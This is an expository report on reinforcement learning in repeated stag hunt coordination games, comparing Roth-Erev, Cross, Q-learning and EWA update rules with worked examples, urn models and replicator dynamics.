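# Reinforcement learning in repeated coordination games

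## Coordination games and learning from payoffs

In a coordination game, two or more agents do best by choosing matching actions, and more than one match is stable. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Americans drive on the right and the British on the left, and either habit works as long as everyone on the road shares it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the American rule as a clear example of a social convention, a regularity that people could have settled differently.

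It is easy to see why such a habit lasts, but harder to explain how agents arrive at one habit and not the other, especially if they cannot talk and do not reason about each other. One family of answers assumes only that the agents play the same game repeatedly and that each becomes more likely to repeat actions that have given it high payoffs. This is reinforcement learning, and people, animals and computer programs can all do it.

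### Stag and Hare

Two players with two actions each are enough to raise most of the problems. Rousseau supplied the story in his *Discourse on Inequality*: hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and then a hare runs past one of them. As Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out, Rousseau left open what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, so anyone who wants a game has to fill in the numbers. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, filled them in like this, with the agent's payoff first and the partner's second:

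| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| **Agent plays Hare** | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Stag pays 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Hare pays 0.75 whatever the partner does.

Many situations besides hunting have this structure. Hume described two men in a rowing boat, each of whom does worst if he rows while the other rests. In economics, van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, list several more, such as carrying produce to a market where nobody else may turn up, or working hard in a team whose output depends on everyone's effort. In their game, the safe payoff is x, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and Stag and Hare is the case where x is 0.75.

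A repeated game is the same game played over many rounds. In each round, both agents choose at the same time and collect their payoffs. Much of the classical theory of repeated games concerns players who look ahead and choose a plan for the whole series. The agents here instead look back at what they have earned, so repetition matters because it gives them payoffs to learn from.

The two cells in the table where both players choose the same action are Nash equilibria. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy yields the highest payoff that player can expect against the strategies of the others. If both players choose Stag, a player who alone switches to Hare drops from 1 to 0.75. If both choose Hare, a player who alone switches to Stag drops from 0.75 to 0. The two mismatched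 cells are not equilibria, because either player would gain by switching to the other's action.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, if players may also choose at random. When a game has several equilibria, the proof does not show which one players will reach.

### The 0.75 threshold

Suppose an agent thinks its partner will play Stag with probability p. Playing Stag yields 1 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is p. Hare always yields 0.75, so Stag is the better choice only if p is above 0.75.

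Hare is the better reply even to a partner who plays Stag seven times in ten. An agent who plays Hare when the partner plays Stag gives up 0.25, while an agent who plays Stag when the partner plays Hare gives up 0.75. Stag is therefore the better reply only if the partner plays Stag more than three times as often as Hare.

Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, state the rule for any two-action coordination game that is the same for both players. Let a be the payoff when both play the first action and d the payoff when both play the second. Let b be the payoff from playing the first action alone, and c the payoff from playing the second against a partner on the first. The first action is the better choice when the partner plays it with a probability above

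(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

With Stag as the first action, this is 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.75), which is 0.75 again. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4, 0 and 3 and gets the same threshold because only the ratios matter.

The formula assumes an agent who cares only about the average payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues calculate how far risk preferences can move the threshold. In their example game, the formula gives a threshold of two thirds. A strongly risk-seeking agent would choose the high-paying action if only about 2 percent of possible partners were playing it, while a moderately risk-averse agent would need 88 percent.

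The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each agent plays Stag with probability 0.75. Both actions then have the same expected payoff, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy. This equilibrium is unstable because if one agent plays Stag slightly more often, Stag becomes strictly better for the other, and if it plays Stag slightly less often, Hare becomes strictly better.

### Three meanings of "dominant"

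The literature uses the word "dominant" in three senses, and confusing them makes nonsense of the subject.

An action is strictly dominant if it is the best choice whatever the partner does. A coordination game has no such action. In the stag hunt, for example, a player does best by matching the partner's choice, whether that is Stag or Hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is strictly dominant. In Skyrms's version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff whether the partner cooperates or defects.

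Skyrms also shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In his example, the game continues after each round with probability 0.6, and each player chooses either to always defect or to cooperate until the other defects. The expected totals are 7.5 each for two conditional cooperators and 5 each for two constant defectors. If the plans differ, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 4. Each plan is now the best response to itself, so defection is no longer dominant, and conditional cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it.

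The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. Here that is Stag and Stag, where each player gets 1 rather than 0.75.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a partner who picks each action with probability one half. Against such a partner, Stag pays 0.5 on average and Hare pays 0.75, so Hare and Hare is risk-dominant. Equivalently, the threshold for Stag is above one half. In van Damme and Carlsson's notation, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant whenever x is greater than 1/2. If x were 0.4, Stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the game would be much less interesting.

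The rest of this report uses "dominant" only in the terms "strictly dominant", "payoff-dominant" and "risk-dominant". An action takes the label of its equilibrium, so Stag is the payoff-dominant action and Hare is the risk-dominant one.

There is an old argument about which of the two should win. Van Damme and Carlsson report that many game theorists would argue for Stag on the grounds that the players would agree on it if they could talk and, since both know this, can agree without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson are not convinced, because this argument comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They give the example of a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but many people would hesitate, and with good reason, because by the threshold formula accepting makes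 sense only if the stranger accepts with a probability above 0.9. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both criteria, ranked payoff dominance first in their 1988 book while admitting that the ranking was hard to justify. Harsanyi dropped that ranking in a later theory.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a stag hunt experiment with learning programs that differed in risk aversion. The less risk-averse programs converged on Stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse ones settled on Hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters then disturbed the partner's behaviour, the programs playing Hare kept most of their returns, but returns fell sharply for those playing Stag.

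Payoff dominance and risk dominance do not conflict in two variants. In a pure matching game, such as choosing a side of the road, both matches pay the same, so neither is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant and the players only need to choose the same one. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a Bach concert and the other Stravinsky. Going together pays 2 to the person who prefers that concert and 1 to the other, and going separately pays nothing. Neither match is payoff-dominant, because the players rank them in opposite orders.

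### Learning from payoffs and learning about the partner

Van Damme and Carlsson note that both matches in Stag and Hare survive even the strictest tests that game theorists have proposed for ruling out implausible equilibria. Skyrms adds that a theory of rational choice can describe what a hunter should do given a belief about the partner, but usually cannot explain how hunters who expect Hare come to expect Stag. Learning theorists instead specify how agents adjust from one round to the next and work out where those adjustments lead.

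Players adjust in two main ways. A belief learner uses past play to predict what the partner will do, then picks the action that has the highest payoff against that prediction. A payoff-based learner keeps a running weight for each action, called its propensity, without predicting the partner's behavior. The propensity grows with the payoffs the action has earned, and the learner chooses actions with larger propensities more often. The exact formulas vary a good deal.

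Belief learners and payoff-based learners can respond in opposite ways to the same round. Suppose an agent has seen its partner play Stag in three of four rounds, and now plays Hare while the partner plays Stag again. A belief learner raises its estimate of the probability that the partner will play Stag from 0.75 to 4/5, or 0.8, which is above the threshold, so it plays Stag next. A payoff-based learner becomes more inclined to play Hare, because Hare just earned 0.75.

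The difference is due to the foregone payoff, which is what the action not taken would have earned. In this round it was 1. Camerer and Ho's model in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* has a parameter that sets how much weight an agent gives to foregone payoffs. When this parameter is zero, only received payoffs count, and the model reduces to reinforcement learning. When it is one, each action gains strength in proportion to the payoff the agent would expect from it, given beliefs based on past play.

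Payoff-based learning requires much less information. The agent does not need to know the payoff table, see its partner's choices, or even know that it has a partner. However, the agent cannot always infer its partner's choice from its own payoff, which matters a great deal in Stag and Hare. An agent playing Stag can tell what its partner did because it gets 1 if the partner played Stag and 0 if the partner played Hare. An agent playing Hare gets 0.75 either way, so it cannot tell if its partner has switched to Stag and is waiting for it to do the same.

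### The law of effect

The idea behind payoff-based learning is older than game theory. Nyarko and Schotter trace it to psychology and to the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike drew from his work on animals. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike wrote that when an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur when it does. Discomfort has the opposite effect. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the bond between situation and response strengthens or weakens.

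Most of Thorndike's terms translate directly into games. The situation is the game, which recurs every round, the response is an action, the satisfaction is a payoff, and the bond is a propensity. Discomfort is harder to translate because the payoff table contains only numbers, and none of them is marked as discomfort. Whether a payoff of 0 should weaken Stag or merely fail to strengthen it depends on the payoff the agent was aiming for, and learning rules handle this case differently.

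Thorndike also wrote that a slightly satisfying response that occurs often may form a closer connection than a more satisfying one that occurs rarely. This closely fits Stag and Hare, since Hare gives an agent 0.75 every time it is chosen, while Stag gives 1 only in rounds when the partner also chooses it.

Thorndike believed that the law of effect, together with a companion law about repetition, accounted for all learning, including human learning. The law is useful here even if only some agents adjust this way some of the time.

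### Two learners at once

An animal learning to open a box faces a fixed problem, since the latch works the same way on every trial. When two agents learn together, the problem each one faces changes as the other learns. One agent's choice affects its partner's payoff, which affects what the partner does next, and that affects what the first agent earns.

Suppose both agents begin by playing Stag half the time, so that Stag pays each of them 0.5 on average. After a few lucky rounds on Hare, the first agent's chance of playing Stag falls to 0.4. Stag now pays the partner only 0.4 on average, so the partner drifts toward Hare as well, which lowers the first agent's average payoff from Stag. The same feedback can also favor Stag. If both agents happen to play Stag together several times early on, and each now plays it with probability 0.8, then Stag pays 0.8 on average, more than Hare, and each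 further success makes the next more likely.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two such agents playing a stag hunt. The agents do not know the payoffs and are equally likely to choose Stag or Hare at the start, so there is a one-in-four chance that both choose Stag in the first round and discover the payoff for doing so. In the basic version of the model, both agents in every pair ended up choosing the same action. Some pairs settled permanently on Stag and others on Hare, even though they had the same game and learning rule.

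We need to explain which action wins, what about the payoffs, the learning rule or the early rounds decides it, and how the answer depends on whom agents meet. Skyrms and Pemantle compare a player who is doing badly to a bullied child, who can learn to fight better or learn to run away. An agent whose Stag keeps failing can change its action or change its partner, and the threshold shows how much changing partners could be worth. In a large population where one agent in five plays Stag, a Stag player who meets partners at random earns about 0.2 a round, while a Hare player earns 0.75. If the Stag players have learned to seek each other out, they earn 1 a round, and the Hare players still earn 0.75.

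## How one payoff changes the next choice

An agent whose choice of Stag has just failed may switch to Hare at once, gradually or not at all, depending on its learning rule. The rule specifies what the agent stores between rounds, how a payoff changes that stored information, and how the agent uses it to choose. The rules below all fit the law of effect, but agents with different rules can respond differently to the same three payoffs, with one leaning toward Stag and another close to indifferent.

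### The Roth-Erev rule

The simplest rule adds up payoffs. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, wanted to describe how people's choices change over an experiment, using only information the players have. An agent starts with a positive propensity for each action. After each round, it adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it played and leaves the other propensities alone. It then plays each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the total. If S and H are the propensities for Stag and Hare, the rule is

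after playing Stag: S becomes S + payoff

after playing Hare: H becomes H + payoff

chance of Stag = S / (S + H).

Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that statisticians proposed the same procedure for assigning patients in clinical trials. An urn holds one type of ball for each treatment. The researcher draws a ball at random, gives the next patient the matching treatment, and puts the ball back. If the treatment works, the researcher adds another ball of the same type. The propensities in the learning model correspond to the numbers of balls, except that they can grow by fractions, so a payoff of 0.75 adds three quarters of a ball.

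The ratio of the starting propensities sets the odds in the first round, and their sum determines how much the early payoffs count. If both start at 1, a single success with Stag raises the chance of Stag from 1/2 to 2/3. If both start at 10, it rises only to 11/21, or 0.524. Roth and Erev ran their simulations with a starting total of 10, about the size of the payoffs in their games. A total of 100 slowed early learning somewhat but did not seem to change anything else.

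Roth and Erev also tried a version with discounting, or forgetting. After adding the payoff, the agent multiplies all its propensities by a factor slightly below one, such as 0.999. This does not affect the next choice, because the ratios between the propensities stay the same. But it keeps their sum from growing forever, so later payoffs still have a noticeable effect on the agent's choices. If an agent earns 0.75 a round and the factor is 0.999, the sum levels off near 750, where discounting removes as much each round as the payoff adds. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, found that forgetting and some experimentation improved the rule's predictions of what people do.

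### Cross's rule

An agent can also skip the propensities and adjust its probabilities directly. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller built such a learning theory in the 1950s, and the economist John Cross later applied it to economic behavior. Börgers and Sarin study a version of it in games in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*. The full Bush-Mosteller rule can include an aspiration level, so that a payoff below that level makes the action less likely. Cross's rule has no aspiration level and treats every positive payoff as a reward.

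Let p be the chance of Stag, u the payoff and θ (theta) the learning rate. Then

after playing Stag: p becomes p + θu(1 − p)

after playing Hare: p becomes p − θup.

After each round, the probability of the action just played rises by a fraction θu of its distance from one, where θ is the learning rate and u is the payoff. With a learning rate of 0.5, a successful Stag, which pays 1, closes half of that distance, and Hare, which pays 0.75, closes 37.5 percent. The payoffs need to be scaled so that θu stays between 0 and 1.

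### Q-learning with a softmax choice

Q-learning comes from computer science. In its general form, a program estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state of its environment. A repeated game can be treated as a single state, so the agent needs only one estimate per action, called its Q-value. Kianercy and Galstyan (2013), in *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents*, use this stateless form for agents who choose partners as well as actions. Their agents meet many times between updates and learn from average payoffs. The agent here updates after every round:

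Q becomes Q + α(u − Q).

The learner updates only the Q-value of the action it played. That Q-value moves toward the payoff by a fraction α (alpha), the learning rate, of the gap between them. If α is 0.5, the latest payoff from an action makes up half of its Q-value, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A Q-value is therefore an average that favors recent payoffs, unlike a Roth-Erev propensity, which is a sum.

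The agent then chooses with the softmax rule, also called the logit rule:

chance of Stag = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q for Stag − Q for Hare) / T)).

T is the temperature. When it is close to zero, the agent almost always plays the action with the higher Q-value, and when it is very high, the agent chooses almost at random. At a temperature of 0.25, if Stag's Q-value is 0.25 higher than the other action's, the agent plays Stag with probability 0.73.

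### The same three rounds under each rule

Suppose an agent plays Stag alone and gets 0, then plays Hare and gets 0.75, then plays Stag along with its partner and gets 1. In the table, the Roth-Erev agent starts with both propensities at 1, the Cross agent has a learning rate of 0.5, and the Q-learner has initial Q-values of 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.25.

| Chance of Stag | Roth-Erev | Cross | Q-learning |
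|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After Stag alone (0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After Hare (0.75) | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.182 |
| After Stag together (1) | 0.533 | 0.656 | 0.622 |

The first round's payoff of 0 has no effect under any of the rules. The Roth-Erev agent adds 0 to a propensity, the Cross agent leaves its choice probabilities unchanged, and the Q-learner's estimate was already 0 and stays there.

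In the second round, the Roth-Erev agent's propensity for Hare rises to 1.75, so its chance of Stag is 1/2.75, or 0.364. The Cross agent reduces its chance of Stag by 37.5 percent, from 0.5 to 0.3125. The Q-learner's estimate for Hare rises to 0.375. Dividing this lead over Stag by the temperature gives 1.5, so its chance of Stag is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 0.182.

In the third round, the propensity for Stag rises to 2 and the chance of Stag to 2/3.75, or 0.533. The Cross agent's chance of Stag rises by half of its remaining distance from 1, which is 0.6875, to reach 0.656. The Q-learner's estimate for Stag rises to 0.5, which is 0.125 above its estimate for Hare, so its chance of Stag is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.622.

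The order of the three final numbers depends on the settings. The Roth-Erev agent would have ended at 0.506 with initial propensities of 10, and at 0.549 with initial propensities of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

### What a failed Stag costs

A payoff of zero adds nothing to the Roth-Erev propensities, so an agent that played Stag and failed a hundred times in a row would be as likely to play Stag afterwards as before. Discounting does not change this, since it shrinks both propensities by the same proportion. When Stag fails, the agent only misses out on reinforcement. Stag becomes less likely only after rounds in which the agent plays Hare and gets 0.75. The same is true under Cross's rule.

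A Q-learner lowers its estimate of an action after a failure if it had expected something better. Suppose the three rounds come in a different order, with Hare first, then the successful Stag, then the failed one. The Roth-Erev agent still ends with a 0.533 chance of choosing Stag and the Cross agent with 0.656, because a payoff of zero doesn't change their probabilities. But the Q-learner now ends up preferring Hare, because the failed round lowers its estimate for Stag from 0.5 to 0.25, below its 0.375 for Hare. Its chance of choosing Stag drops to 0.378.

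Order can matter under Cross's rule too, but for a different reason. If the successful Stag comes before Hare, the chance of Stag rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.469, because each reward shrinks the effect of earlier ones. Without discounting, a Roth-Erev agent's probabilities depend only on the total each action has earned, so order never matters.

### Steps that shrink and steps that do not

Roth-Erev adds each payoff to a growing total, so later payoffs change the probabilities less. If an agent has propensities of 1 and 1, one successful Stag raises its probability of choosing Stag from 0.5 to 0.667. If the propensities have reached 50 and 50, the same success raises it only to 0.505. A Cross agent with a learning rate of 0.5 would go from 0.5 to 0.75 in both cases. Bush and Mosteller called this property independence of path, meaning that the size of a change depends on the current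 probabilities and not on how much experience led to them.

Roth and Erev wanted steps that shrink because people improve quickly when they begin practicing a task and more slowly later on, a pattern psychologists call the power law of practice. But shrinking steps also make an experienced agent slow to respond when its partner changes. After 10,000 rounds of Hare, a Roth-Erev agent that started with propensities of 1 has a total propensity of about 7,500, so one successful Stag adds only about 1/7,500 to its chance of playing Stag again. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same success adds about ten times as much. In a Cross agent with a learning rate of 0.5, it would raise the chance of playing Stag to at least 0.5, although after so many rounds of Hare the agent would almost never try Stag.

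How fast the steps shrink also depends on what the agent has earned. After a hundred successes with Stag, an agent's propensities total 102, and another success changes its choice probabilities only slightly. If all hundred attempts had failed, the total would still be 2, and the next success would change those probabilities as much as a new agent's first success. The economist Brian Arthur proposed a variant that removes this difference. As Hopkins and Posch describe it, the agent rescales its propensities every round so that their total grows by a fixed amount, and the steps shrink on the same schedule whatever the agent earns.

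A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate always moves its estimate by the same fraction of the gap between that estimate and the new payoff. If the rate for each action is instead one over the number of times the learner has played it, each Q-value is the average of that action's payoffs, and new payoffs have less and less effect on it.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

Suppose every payoff in Stag and Hare goes up by 1. Playing Stag alone now pays 1, Hare pays 1.75, and Stag with a partner pays 2. The equilibria and the threshold of 0.75 stay the same because they depend only on differences between payoffs.

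A Roth-Erev agent behaves differently because a failed Stag choice now earns a reward. In the three-round history, the failed Stag choice in round one raises the chance of choosing Stag from 0.5 to 0.667. Choosing Hare in round two lowers that chance to 0.421, and it ends at 0.593 after round three, compared with 0.533 in the original game.

Over many rounds, the constant also slows learning down. Hopkins and Posch give a formula for the average change in an action's probability. Apart from a small error, it is

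probability of the action × (its expected payoff − the agent's average payoff) / total propensity.

Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the difference between payoffs, but it does increase the accumulated total. If the constant is 10, after 100 rounds the total is at least ten times what the same choices would have produced in the original game, so the agent drifts toward the better action at less than a tenth of the speed.

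Subtracting a constant from every payoff can make propensities negative. If the constant is 0.75, choosing Stag alone yields −0.75. Doing so twice would lower a starting propensity of 1 to −0.5, and the agent could no longer compute a probability from it. For this reason, Hopkins and Posch assume that all payoffs are positive.

On average, Cross's rule is less sensitive to a constant added to every payoff. The expected change in p, the chance of Stag, is θp(1 − p) times the difference between the two actions' expected payoffs, so the constant cancels out. But it still affects individual rounds. With a learning rate θ of 0.5 and 0.25 added to every payoff, a failed Stag raises the chance of Stag from 0.5 to 0.563.

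For a Q-learner, the effect of adding a constant to every payoff depends on the starting Q-values. If they rise by the same constant, the differences between Q-values stay the same and so do the choices. If they stay at 0, the first action the agent tries gains a large early advantage. A separate weakness of softmax is that its choices depend on the unit of payment. If an experimenter counts payoffs in cents instead of dollars without changing the temperature, every difference becomes a hundred times larger and the agent almost always picks the action with the higher Q-value. A Roth-Erev agent behaves the same in either unit if its starting propensities are converted too.

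Adding a constant to every payoff can also change people's choices. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, start from an experiment in which subjects guessed 500 times which of two events would happen. One event came up 70 percent of the time, so the best strategy was to guess it every time. One group earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, another group 2 and −2, and a third 0 and −4. The first group, which could not lose points, picked the more likely event significantly less often than the other two.

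Erev and colleagues found a similar small effect in a two-player game. Players who could win or lose half a point chose the action with the better record 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for players who won either one point or nothing. But subtracting a larger constant from every payoff did not make the effect larger. In another guessing experiment, one group earned 6 or 2 points and another lost 2 or 6, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

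One way to model these results is to subtract a reference point from each payoff and add the difference to the propensity. In the version Erev and colleagues tested, the reference point starts at zero and moves slowly toward the payoffs the agent has been getting. This produced the slower learning in the group that could not lose. But the model predicts that if 100 points were added to every payoff, people would still be guessing nearly at random after 500 rounds, even if one guess were always right. The reference point would take more than 100 rounds to catch up, and until then both guesses would earn large rewards.

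Confusingly, Erev and colleagues list the 1995 Roth-Erev model among those that predict no effect from adding a constant to every payoff. That would be true of a version that first subtracts the lowest possible payoff, but the basic rule adds payoffs as they are, so a constant changes its probabilities, as the arithmetic above shows. The payoff of exactly 0 for a lone Stag therefore matters in Stag and Hare. Adding a constant to every payoff would leave an equilibrium analysis unchanged, but a Roth-Erev agent would learn differently.

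### EWA and foregone payoffs

None of these rules uses the foregone payoff. Experience-weighted attraction learning, or EWA, can include it. An attraction is this model's version of a propensity, and the agent also keeps a measure of its experience, N. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, set out the update in two steps, which in Camerer and Ho's symbols are

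new N = ρ × old N + 1

new attraction = (φ × old N × old attraction + weight × payoff) / new N.

Each round, the agent updates the attraction of every action, including those it did not play. It gives the payoff it received a weight of 1 and the foregone payoff of each other action a weight of δ (delta), a number from 0 to 1. φ (phi) controls memory. At 1 the agent keeps its old attractions in full, and at 0 it forgets them immediately. ρ (rho) controls how the experience weight N builds up. If ρ is 0, N stays at 1 and attractions are sums of payoffs, as in Roth-Erev. If ρ equals φ, they are weighted averages. The agent then usually chooses by softmax.

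According to *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, EWA becomes cumulative reinforcement when δ and ρ are both 0, and belief learning when δ is 1 and ρ equals φ.

Running EWA with foregone payoffs requires knowing what the partner did when the agent played Hare, which the three-round history doesn't include. Suppose the partner played Stag in that round. The payoffs over the three rounds would then be 0, 1 and 1 for Stag, and 0.75 each time for Hare. With full memory (φ = 1), ρ = 0, starting attractions of 0 and a temperature of 0.25, the results for the agent are as follows.

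| Weight on foregone payoffs (δ) | Attraction of Stag | Attraction of Hare | Chance of Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.269 |

The more weight the agent gives to foregone payoffs, the less it plays Stag. This is reasonable, because the partner played Stag in only two of three rounds, below the 0.75 threshold. The agent with δ = 0 prefers Stag because it ignores the 0.75 that Hare would have paid in the first and third rounds.

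Ignoring foregone payoffs can also keep an agent on Hare while its partner plays Stag. In each such round, the attraction of Stag gains δ and that of Hare gains 0.75, so Stag catches up only if δ is above 0.75. At δ = 0.5, the agent's preference for Hare grows every round.

An agent moves from Stag to Hare much more easily than from Hare to Stag. If it plays Stag while its partner plays Hare, Stag gains nothing and Hare gains 0.75δ, so any positive weight δ on foregone payoffs pushes the agent toward Hare. An agent that gives these payoffs partial weight can abandon Stag when its partner plays Hare, then fail to return when its partner switches to Stag.

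Pangallo and colleagues find that ignoring foregone payoffs can also help players. In one prisoner's dilemma they study, learners can settle on mutual cooperation if δ, the weight they give to foregone payoffs, is below 2/3, because the higher payoff from defecting then counts too little to make them switch.

An agent that does not know the payoff table might still learn about foregone payoffs from other people. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) gives the example of someone drinking coffee alone who sees colleagues enjoying a conversation in the coffee shop across the street.

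Funai adds foregone payoffs to the Roth-Erev rule, multiplied by a weight like δ, and keeps probabilities proportional to propensities. This combination can prevent agents from settling on one action. In a pure matching game with a payoff of 2 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, Funai proves that if the weight is above about 0.65, both players end up choosing each action half the time. The combination would also keep an agent from settling on Stag in Stag and Hare. With full weight on foregone payoffs and a partner who always plays Stag, the propensities for Stag and Hare grow by 1 and 0.75 each round. The agent's chance of playing Stag therefore approaches 1/1.75, or 0.57, even though Stag has the higher payoff in every round.

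## Why early success locks an action in

Under the basic Roth-Erev rule, an agent can come to favor one action over another even if both have the same payoff. The simplest case is a single agent choosing between two actions that always have a payoff of 1. The agent's propensities grow like the number of balls of each color in a Pólya urn. This urn works like the clinical-trial urn, except that every draw adds a ball of the color drawn. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball.

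If the first ball drawn is red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Later draws don't tend to reverse this. With two red balls and one blue, the share of red goes to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so on average it stays at 2/3. As balls accumulate, each new one tends to change the share less, so the share eventually settles.

Skyrms and Pemantle, who use such urns to model how agents choose partners, explain where the share of red balls settles. The order of the draws does not affect their probability. For example, red-red-blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and red-blue-red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. After any number of draws, every possible count of red balls is therefore equally likely, so the final share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first draw is red, red has a 3 in 4 chance of ending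 up with more than half. Economists have used the same model to explain why firms' market shares can stabilize at seemingly random levels.

Larger starting weights reduce the bias. The final share has a standard deviation around one half of 0.29 with one ball of each color, 0.11 with ten of each, and 0.035 with a hundred of each.

This bias is lasting, but it is not yet lock-in, because the agent keeps choosing both colors. If one action has a higher average payoff and the payoffs never change, even the bias disappears. Hopkins and Posch cite a proof that the clinical-trial urn eventually assigns only the treatment with the highest success rate. By the same logic, a Roth-Erev agent whose partner kept playing Stag 80 percent of the time would eventually settle on Stag, however poor its early results. For an agent to lock in to Hare when Stag could have given it a higher payoff, its partner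 must be learning too.

### The first rounds of Stag and Hare

Two Roth-Erev agents choose between Stag and Hare, each starting with a propensity of 1 for each action.

| First round | Probability | Chance of Stag afterwards | Chance that both play Stag next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Stag | 1/4 | 0.667 for each | 0.444 |
| One plays Stag, one Hare | 1/2 | 0.500 for the Stag player, 0.364 for the Hare player | 0.182 |
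| Both play Hare | 1/4 | 0.364 for each | 0.132 |

A pair that starts with a joint Stag is more than three times as likely to play Stag together in the second round as a pair that starts with a joint Hare. The urn has the same feedback, but in the game a success also raises Stag's expected payoff, because the partner now chooses Stag more often.

One joint Stag leaves each agent with a partner who plays Stag two thirds of the time, but Stag is the better choice only when that probability is above 0.75. A second joint Stag raises the probability to exactly 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.8. The chance of two in a row is 1 in 9, and the chance of three is 1 in 16. Pairs can also pass the threshold without an unbroken run of joint Stags, but most move away from it at first.

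### The average path

To see which way a pair tends to move, let x be the first agent's chance of playing Stag, y the partner's, and Q the first agent's total propensity. Three things can happen to x in a round:

- With probability xy, both play Stag. The agent earns 1 and x rises by (1 − x) / (Q + 1).
- With probability x(1 − y), the agent plays Stag alone and x stays the same.
- With probability 1 − x, the agent plays Hare. It earns 0.75 and x falls by 0.75x / (Q + 0.75).

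Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives the expected motion. When Q is large, the two denominators are almost equal to Q, and the result is close to

x(1 − x)(y − 0.75) / Q.

The partner's expected motion has the same form, with x and y swapped and the partner's own total in place of Q. At the start, when x and y are 0.5 and Q is 2, the approximation gives a fall of 0.031, while the exact fall is 0.027.

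If the steps are small, random ups and downs mostly cancel and the pair stays close to a smooth path. Leaving out the total propensities for the moment, the path follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(y − 0.75)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(x − 0.75).

These are the replicator dynamics for this game. Biologists use them to model populations in which successful types multiply, with x as the share of a type. In a learning model, x is the probability that the agent chooses an action, and it grows in proportion to the gap between what that action earns and what the agent earns on average.

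The factor y − 0.75 is positive when Stag currently has a higher expected payoff than Hare, so whether an agent shifts toward Stag or Hare depends entirely on its partner. The factor x(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as x nears 0 or 1, because an agent that almost always plays one action gets little experience of the other.

The agents' probabilities of playing Stag stop changing at five points. Four are the combinations in which each agent always plays one action, and the fifth is the mixed equilibrium, where both play Stag with probability 0.75. Only joint Stag and joint Hare are stable. The agents move toward joint Stag if both probabilities are slightly above 0.75, and toward joint Hare if both are slightly below. If one is above and the other below by the same small amount, both move back toward 0.75, but any difference between their distances from 0.75 grows and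 eventually takes the agents to one of the stable points.

### Which starting points lead to Stag

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points whose average path ends there. The path leads to Hare if x and y are both below 0.75, and to Stag if both are above it. If one is above and the other below, the outcome depends on which agent crosses the threshold first.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, find the exact boundary with a quantity that stays constant along each path. For Stag and Hare, that quantity is x³(1 − x) divided by y³(1 − y). It equals 1 at the mixed equilibrium, so it must also equal 1 on every path leading there. The boundary is therefore the curve

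x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y), with x and y different except at 0.75.

The curve runs from the corner where only the first agent plays Stag, through the mixed equilibrium, to the corner where only the second does. If one agent starts with a 0.5 probability of playing Stag, the other has to start above 0.92 for both to end up playing Stag.

Integrating under the curve gives Hare's basin an area of 1/4 + 3π/16, or 0.839, which quantifies Hare's risk dominance. If both starting probabilities were picked uniformly at random, the average path would lead to Hare 84 percent of the time and to Stag the other 16 percent. In Panageas and Piliouras's stag hunt, where the threshold is two thirds instead of three quarters, Hare's basin is smaller, at 73.6 percent.

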